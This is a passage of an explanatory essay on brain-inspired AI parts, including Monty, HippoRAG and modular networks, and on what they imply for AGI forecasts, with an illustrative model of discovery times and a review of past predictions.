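The uniformity of the cortex suggests that parts would be easier to join if they were all the same. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, follows Mountcastle in treating the cortical column as the repeated unit. Hawkins's theory is that every column learns models of whole objects, using cells similar to grid cells to track which part of the object its patch of skin or retina is sensing. The project's first system is called Monty, after Mountcastle.

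Monty's version of a column is a program called a learning module. All of Monty's parts exchange messages in one format, which gives a position and orientation in shared coordinates along with features such as colour. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) explains that engineers can therefore change the type of learning module without changing the sensors or the motor system.

Learning modules can also combine their hypotheses about an object, which the project calls voting. Suppose one sensor touches a mug's rim and another is 8 cm away. The first module has two hypotheses, a mug or a bowl, and computes what should be at the second sensor's position under each, which is the handle for the mug and empty space for the bowl. If the second module has evidence that its sensor is touching a handle, both modules rate the mug as more likely. A vote counts only if the positions agree, so it isn't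 enough for both modules to detect something mug-like.

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty moved a narrow sensor over one object at a time.

| Condition | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| Orientations it had learned | 98.6% |
| New orientations | 93.0% |
| New orientations and noisy sensors | 88.1% |
| The same, with every surface reported as blue | 73.1% |

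After a single view of each object, Monty named about 50% correctly, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer trained from scratch on the same views. A transformer already trained on 14 million pictures did about as well as Monty at naming objects but worse at judging their orientation. When each learned the 77 objects one after another, Monty forgot little, while the pre-trained transformer lost much of what it had learned earlier.

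Monty used far less computation than the pre-trained transformer, but the transformer was trained on more than 21,000 categories and Monty on only 77 objects. The computation Monty needs to recognize an object also grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. Leadholm and colleagues say they aren't claiming that Monty is better than all other learning systems.

Monty's results are weak evidence on whether different functions can be joined, because one learning module can do the entire task. Adding more modules let Monty decide in fewer steps but left its accuracy about the same. In *The Generalist Brain Module*, Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025) review networks built from repeated modules and think that such modules tend to become generalists that can take whatever role their inputs require. Generalist modules would fit the evidence for neural reuse better than specialists would.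 They add that theoretical results are still lacking but that some experiments are promising, such as those with robots whose modules take over when a limb is removed.

### A model that learned like the animals

Anand Pathak, Richard Granger, Earl Miller and colleagues joined parts at a finer scale. Their model, described in MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animals in learning, enables new discovery*, starts from small circuits of a few neurons that they call primitives. In one, excitatory cells compete through inhibitory cells until only the strongest stay active. The team combined the primitives into four larger structures: a cortex, a striatum, a brainstem and a group of cells that release the neuromodulator acetylcholine.

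The model had to sort patterns of dots into two categories, as animals had done in Miller's laboratory. Early on, bursts of acetylcholine made it try more varied responses. As it learned, its cortex and striatum suppressed the bursts, and its choices became consistent. It learned at almost the same uneven pace as the animals, although the team had not trained it on data from them. Its cortex and striatum also became more synchronised during learning, as Miller had often observed in animals.

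About 20% of the model's neurons were active mainly before mistakes. The team first thought this was a quirk, but when they looked again at their animal recordings, they found the same kind of neuron, which nobody had noticed. The distributional theory of dopamine also predicted something that people had overlooked.

We can't learn much about AGI from the model yet, because sorting dots into two categories is easy for ordinary software, and the team designed all the parts together, revising them until they fit constraints observed in real brains. The title of the team's 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, listed in Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning*, claims the discovery of a neural code. The team's company plans to use such models to develop treatments for brain disorders. The team is adding brain regions and neuromodulators so that the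 model can do more tasks.

### A hippocampus for language models

Attaching a brain-inspired part to a language model is easier than building the whole system from simulated neurons, because the two can exchange text. Language models often answer questions with retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the question. The usual search turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. It struggles if no single passage contains the answer. For example, finding a Stanford professor who studies Alzheimer's disease may require one passage that places Professor Thomas at Stanford and another that describes his research.

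Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024) based HippoRAG on the hippocampal indexing theory. According to this theory, the neocortex stores the content of memories and the hippocampus stores an index of links between them, so part of a memory can bring back the rest. A language model serves as the neocortex and extracts facts such as "Thomas, works at, Stanford" from every passage. These facts form a network of linked names and concepts, which serves as the hippocampus. Another program adds links between near-synonyms.

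To answer a question, HippoRAG starts at the concepts in the question and spreads probability along the links. Suppose "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's" each start with 0.5, Stanford links to Thomas and Lee, and Alzheimer's links to Thomas and Garcia. Each concept splits its probability between its two links, so after one step Thomas has 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while Lee and Garcia have 0.25 each. HippoRAG repeats this, returning to the starting concepts half the time, and retrieves the passages that mention the highest-scoring names.

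The team compared HippoRAG with ColBERTv2, a strong search method at the time, on three sets of questions that each require several facts. The table gives the share of needed passages that appeared in the first five results.

| Questions | ColBERTv2 | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 49.2% | 51.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.2% | 89.1% |
| HotpotQA | 79.3% | 77.7% |

The large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA came partly from the dataset's focus on named entities, which suits HippoRAG. Answering with HippoRAG was also at least ten times cheaper than with a method that searches repeatedly, not counting the cost of building the index.

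HippoRAG soon lost its advantage to better ordinary search. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested newer search models that turn text into numbers. The best of these beat HippoRAG and its rivals on simple facts, on linking facts and on understanding long texts. The team's revised HippoRAG 2 added whole passages to the network and used a language model to discard irrelevant facts. It averaged 7 points more than the best ordinary search on questions that link facts and did at least as well on the others.

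HippoRAG's central algorithm is a version of PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, and it doesn't simulate hippocampal cells. The idea of keeping an index separate from the content came from the brain, much as DeepMind took ideas from the brain rather than finished algorithms. Other systems follow the same approach. *CraniMem* (2026) limits what an AI agent's memory takes in and how large it can grow, and *CodaRAG* (2026) draws on the theory of two learning systems that Hassabis and colleagues connected to experience replay.

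### What trained networks do unprompted

Engineers may not need to join separate parts if training a single network produces parts that are already joined. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give animals. Some tasks required the network to respond toward a cue, while others required it to respond away from the cue, wait before responding, or compare two cues. The training did not require units to specialise, but many formed clusters that mattered for particular groups of tasks.

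The network also combined skills. A separate input told it which task to do, and the team could get it to perform one task by adding and subtracting the inputs for others:

wait, then respond away ≈ respond away + (wait, then respond toward) − respond toward

In 2024 Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo found reused parts in networks of this kind, which they call dynamical motifs. Each motif is a pattern of activity over time that carries out one computation. For example, all the tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states, similar to the ring that can model a grid module. Networks that had learned these motifs could reuse them to learn new tasks quickly. When the units' activity could only be positive, each motif used its own clusters of units, and removing a cluster damaged the tasks that relied on it. So whether a reusable computation has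 its own separate group of cells can depend on the kind of cell.

People designed these tasks from a few shared steps, so reusing parts helps. Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2021) found less reuse in several common kinds of network. Networks that had to add either of two pairs of numbers mostly learned addition separately for each pair, although one adder would have worked for both.

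Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie (2022) tested whether training produces useful modules when a task can be divided into parts. They generated data from a known set of rules, so that the ideal network would have one module for each rule. The team told some networks which rule applied, and these did best, especially when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn which module to use gained much less. They often spread a rule over several modules or left some modules almost unused.

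It is hard to train a network to choose a module. If the network runs only its chosen module, a small change in the weights usually leaves the choice the same, so the error doesn't show how to adjust it. If it runs all the modules and mixes their outputs, ordinary training works, but the network loses the computational savings of running only one, and there is less pressure on the modules to specialise.

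### Is modularity basic to intelligence?

In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) argues that both kinds of intelligence depend on modularity, and that engineers can learn from the brain which functions should have their own modules. As evidence, he cites Yang's clusters and simulations in which networks became modular when their goals kept changing but shared the same sub-goals, or when long connections were penalized. He also argues for separate modules for separate problems from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats all others on every possible problem.

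The theorem supports him less than he thinks. It averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, but the problems people care about share a lot of structure. A system made of modules is also a single learning method, so the theorem applies to it too.

His definition of modularity is another weakness. He calls a system modular if its subsystems have strong connections inside and weak ones between them, but he counts the layers of an ordinary deep network as modules, even though units in such a layer usually connect only to units in neighbouring layers, not to one another. If layers count, nearly every AI system is modular, and the claim doesn't help anyone choose between designs.

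The best evidence against Salatiello comes from language models with a design called mixture of experts, which he counts as modular. Each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and the model runs only a few of them for each word. For the same amount of computation, these models usually make fewer errors than models that run their whole network. But when the French company Mistral AI examined its model Mixtral in 2024, it found no obvious tendency for experts to specialise by topic. Splitting the network saved computation but didn't produce anything like a module for mathematics or memory. The experts may divide the work in a way nobody has recognised, but in that case a list of the brain's functions wouldn't have helped to design them.

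Nobody has built a general system from brain-derived parts. Of the attempts, Spaun covers the widest range of tasks, but it works mainly with digits. The most general AI systems are language models that developers train as a whole and then connect, through text, to search engines, calculators and other programs. There seems to be no published case where adding a brain-derived part beat end-to-end training with equal compute on a broad set of tasks. Monty's efficiency gains come from a narrow task. HippoRAG 2 beat other search methods, not a model trained on the same documents. The fixed copy of V1 made networks harder to attack but less accurate on clean images.

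A fair test would give two teams the same data and the same total computation, counting what is needed to build and run the extra part. One team would add the part, and the other would use the computation saved by leaving it out for a larger network or longer training. Both systems would then attempt tasks that neither team had prepared for. Learning continuously without forgetting would be a sensible first task, since Monty did well on a small version of it and it is still hard for ordinary networks.

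## What the dispute implies for forecasts of AGI

Someone who thinks AGI needs ten separate discoveries about the brain should expect a longer wait than someone who thinks it needs one. The two should also look for different signs that it is close. A simple model shows how large the differences can be. Its numbers are invented for illustration and aren't estimates of real dates.

### An illustrative model

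Suppose that AGI requires ten brain algorithms, that neuroscientists look for all of them at once, and that each one has a 10% yearly rate of discovery, whatever happens to the others. While all ten are unknown, discoveries come at a rate of 10 × 0.1 = 1 a year, so the first takes a year on average. The second takes 1/0.9, or about 1.1 years. The last one takes 10 years by itself. The average total is

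10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 years

If an algorithm takes 10 years to find on average, at a constant rate of discovery, the chance of finding a single core algorithm within ten years is 63%. If AGI needs ten such algorithms, each found independently, the chance of finding all of them in that time is about 1%.

Early progress on the ten algorithms would make AGI seem closer than it is. Researchers would find the first five in 6.5 years on average, which suggests 13 years for all ten, but the other five would take another 23. If the algorithms are useless until all ten are known, a company could have nine of them and still have no product, so there would be no early products to show that AGI is near. If they are useful alone, as the TD rule is, products would appear along the way. If AGI depends on a single algorithm, there is no partial progress to measure, and until the algorithm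 is found, its discovery is as likely in one year as in the next.

The result depends heavily on some assumptions and much less on others:

| Assumption | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One algorithm at 10% a year | 10 years |
| Ten components at 10% a year each | 29 years |
| Twenty components at 10% a year each | 36 years |
| Ten components at 5% a year each | 59 years |
| Nine components at 10% a year and one at 2% | 57 years |
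| Ten components, seven of which engineers already have | 18 years |

Doubling the number of components adds only seven years, because researchers look for them all at the same time. Halving the rate of discovery doubles the wait, and a single component that is hard to find lengthens it by nearly as much.

The model also assumes that finding one component doesn't help with the others. If one learning rule supplied several of them, the average would fall toward 10 years. Allen's complexity brake would slow the search instead. If the rate starts at 10% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, researchers have about an 86% chance of ever finding a given component and less than a one-in-four chance of finding all ten. If Pessoa is right that many functions have no separate algorithm, the rate for those is zero and nobody completes the list. That would make the brain route about as slow as whole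 brain emulation, but it wouldn't change forecasts for AI that engineers build in other ways.

If Gershman and Buonomano are right, forecasts of AGI should focus mainly on AI built without brain algorithms. Suppose such AI has a 10% yearly rate of reaching AGI, for an average wait of 10 years. Adding a parallel search for ten brain components, each with the same yearly rate of being found, cuts the average only to 9.1 years, because that search finishes first one time in eleven. Adding instead a search for a single learning algorithm, also at 10%, cuts it to 5 years. So a forecaster should care more about whether Byrnes is right than about whether the adult brain has separable parts.

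### Forecasts that leaned on the brain

Hassabis's 2010 forecast covered only whole brain emulation, the route to AGI that he rejected. He told The Kurzweil Library that AGI by this route was at least 50 years away, which means 2060 or later, and nothing since then has contradicted him. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, describes the closest attempt, a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons at Fudan University in China. It needed 14,000 graphics processors, ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the realistic number. *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts a working human emulation within the next few decades, which is compatible with Hassabis's figure.

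Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, made a bolder forecast. In December 2009 he predicted human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036, according to Al Fin's blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009). He based this partly on hardware, expecting computers that perform 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020. He also thought that what neuroscientists knew about the brain already looked like a sensible design for an AGI. At the end of 2011 he kept his estimate and added that he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems.

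Both of the intermediate predictions were too early. The first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second in the standard test did so in 2022. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, also came in 2022, but it could not process sound. Yet Legg has barely moved his main date. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg expects full AGI, which would include feats such as inventing scientific theories, three to six years after that. If his forecast comes true, it will be partly for a different reason from the one he gave, since language models don't follow the brain's design.

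Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked much less of neuroscience. Her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* uses the brain only to estimate how much computation it might take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One of her anchors is a human upbringing. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, come to

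10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Ajeya Cotra's highest anchor for the computation needed to train transformative AI was the amount performed by all the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave weight to several anchors, combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and better training methods, and estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she revised the date to 2040.

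Ajeya Cotra's lower anchor was too low by itself, as she expected. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and it was not transformative in her sense. Her biggest mistake was probably about software, and more knowledge of the brain would not have corrected it. She assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that it halves about every eight months. Over ten years, that rate cuts the requirement about 33,000-fold, compared with 16-fold if it halves every 2.5 years.

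Neuroscientists have also struggled to forecast their own field. In August 2026 Patrick Mineault reread *The Future of the Brain*, a 2014 collection of essays by many of the people who planned the field's large projects. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), he concludes that calls for new tools often proved worthwhile even when the proposed method failed, and that turning the results into treatments is still hard. He adds, "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology".

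### Progress without brain components

In *What is the future of intelligence?*, a researcher whose Google team built the next-word predictor for Android keyboards recalls thinking in the 2010s that general intelligence would need a fundamentally new scientific insight, probably one inspired by the brain, and describes this as a mainstream view at the time. As late as October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* that speeding up AI would require investment in basic NeuroAI research. The 27 signatories included Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Doris Tsao.

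AI has since advanced quickly without brain components. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8, and *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's September 2026 flagship 167.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 months later. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure.

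Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra traced citations between the two fields to estimate how much neuroscience contributed to these advances. He writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that recent achievements "owe neuroscience surprisingly little" in how they work. Neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is old concepts. The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page lists two replies. One is that citations miss the influence of people who moved between the fields, as Hassabis did. The other is that the number of brain-inspired AI papers is still rising and that many features of current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. The first reply is fair, but it mostly concerns the past. The second doesn't show where the features came from, because similar features can arise independently in AI and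 the brain.

The figures from Epoch and METR show that forecasters can't treat the pace of neuroscience as an upper limit on the pace of AI progress. The trends may not continue all the way to AGI, because a system could do well on tests and still be held back by one missing ability. The figures are also a poor test of whether brain algorithms could help build AGI, since companies have spent far more on language models than anyone has spent on extracting algorithms from brains.

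In his column for The Transmitter, Buonomano expects AI to keep advancing with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as long as it runs on digital computers. He expects neuroscience to "slowly drift forward". Hinton went further at the CBMM panel in 2023. He had recently concluded that digital systems may be a better form of intelligence, because engineers can make many copies of a model that behave identically. He thought AI might already have taken most of the inspiration it could get from the brain.

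### The gaps that supporters still cite

Supporters of the brain route now argue mostly from the weaknesses of current systems. Hassabis and McCaleb both name continual learning. Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland give a simple example in their book *The Emergent Mind* (reviewed in Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?*, 2026). If you tell a chatbot that Jane's sister Mary has a new baby named Allen, it can tell you who Allen's aunt is. The model keeps no record of the sentence after the conversation ends, while a person would usually remember it.

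Developers get around a model's fixed weights by having it retrieve saved conversations. Suri admits that it's unclear whether such a system reasons or just retrieves the answer. The difference may not matter for many jobs, and an agent can work for hours using notes, without changing its weights. It matters more for skills, which are hard to write down. Henry Molaison, who had amnesia, got better at mirror drawing without remembering his practice. A model that only keeps notes has roughly the opposite problem, since it can record its practice without getting better at the skill.

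Suri and McClelland estimate that a language model learns from about 100,000 times as much text as a person reads in a lifetime. The model also learns only from words and doesn't choose what to study, while people learn from their senses and from the results of their actions. Comparing only text somewhat overstates the models' inefficiency because it leaves out what people see, hear and inherit. Inefficient learning delays AGI only if developers run short of useful data, which is more likely for rare skills than for general knowledge.

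The energy gap is the easiest to measure. The Standard's *Human brain cells that play Doom could power future computers* gives the brain's consumption as about 20 watts and cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, enough to run about 2.4 billion brains, though much of that power was not used for AI.

The Australian company Cortical Labs hopes to save energy by growing living human neurons on chips. In October 2026, it and the Honda Research Institute announced that the neurons had learned to steer toward targets in a simulation, matching or outperforming conventional machine learning models in some setups. Steering toward a target is a very small task for an AI system. Energy affects the cost of AGI more than whether anyone can build it, so the difference in energy use between neurons and conventional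 hardware should change a forecast only if power becomes too scarce or expensive for training.

That leaves continual learning and data efficiency as possible missing components. If they were the last two and only neuroscientists could find them, the illustrative model would give an average wait of 15 years. But engineers are working on both without relying on neuroscience, so the real wait should be shorter than if neuroscientists were working alone.

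### Using AI to find the brain's algorithms

AI might also help researchers find brain algorithms faster. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a language model write short programs to predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies learning from reward. A scoring program tested each one on the data, and the language model then wrote new versions of the best. The best final programs were readable and predicted choices better than the leading models scientists had written by hand.

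Marr wanted an account of the brain to provide a readable program. But a program that predicts an animal's choices may not be the one the animal uses, just as owls and gerbils locate sounds by different methods. The tasks were also simple, and the language model learned from human writing, so it may mostly recombine ideas scientists already had.

According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026), Benjamin Cowley and his colleagues trained large networks to predict how neurons in the macaque visual cortex respond to pictures, beating rival models by more than 30%. They then compressed the networks to about a thousandth of their size, making them small enough to email and simple enough to examine. All the model neurons first broke a picture into simple features such as edges and colours, then combined these in different ways. One group, in visual area V4, responded to dots.

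Many neuroscientists doubt that predicting brain responses leads to an understanding of how brains work. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that the field was divided in November over whether large predictive models will help explain it. Compressing the models is a sensible response to this doubt, and it worked for a visual area. But it hasn't yet given engineers a better vision system, and nobody has done the same for an ability that AI lacks.

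Mapping brains is also getting cheaper. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a wiring map of a mouse's 70 million neurons would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the automated tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. An Asimov Press article now estimates about five years and $100 million, which is at least 70 times cheaper. Its author credits a gel that swells tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can follow the fibres, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system that helps to trace neurons.

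Mapping a circuit does not by itself reveal its algorithm. Biologists published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't fully explain its behaviour. In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, a former manager of the MICrONS project is more hopeful and proposes a new research institute with at least $1 billion in funding. The manager predicts that the institute could map the circuits for decision-making in several species within five years, then quickly use the findings to build language models that reason better. The second step has no precedent, and developers have meanwhile improved models' reasoning with reinforcement learning.

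In the illustrative model, doubling every rate of discovery cuts the wait for ten components from 29 years to 15. Tools for tracing neurons could speed up discovery soon, because they don't need general intelligence. Using recordings and a wiring map to work out how the brain reasons is much harder, and an AI system that could do that might already be close to AGI. In that case, the largest speed-up would come too late to change the date of AGI much.

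David Sussillo has worked in both neuroscience and AI, spending almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. He helped to find the reusable dynamical motifs in trained networks and signed the 2022 call for NeuroAI. In an October 2026 interview with The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, he discussed how the fields had diverged and where they might still meet. According to the magazine's caption, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still offer insights for AI in the long term. If that order is right, forecasters who expect AGI soon should give brain discoveries little weight, and those who expect current methods to stall should give them much more.
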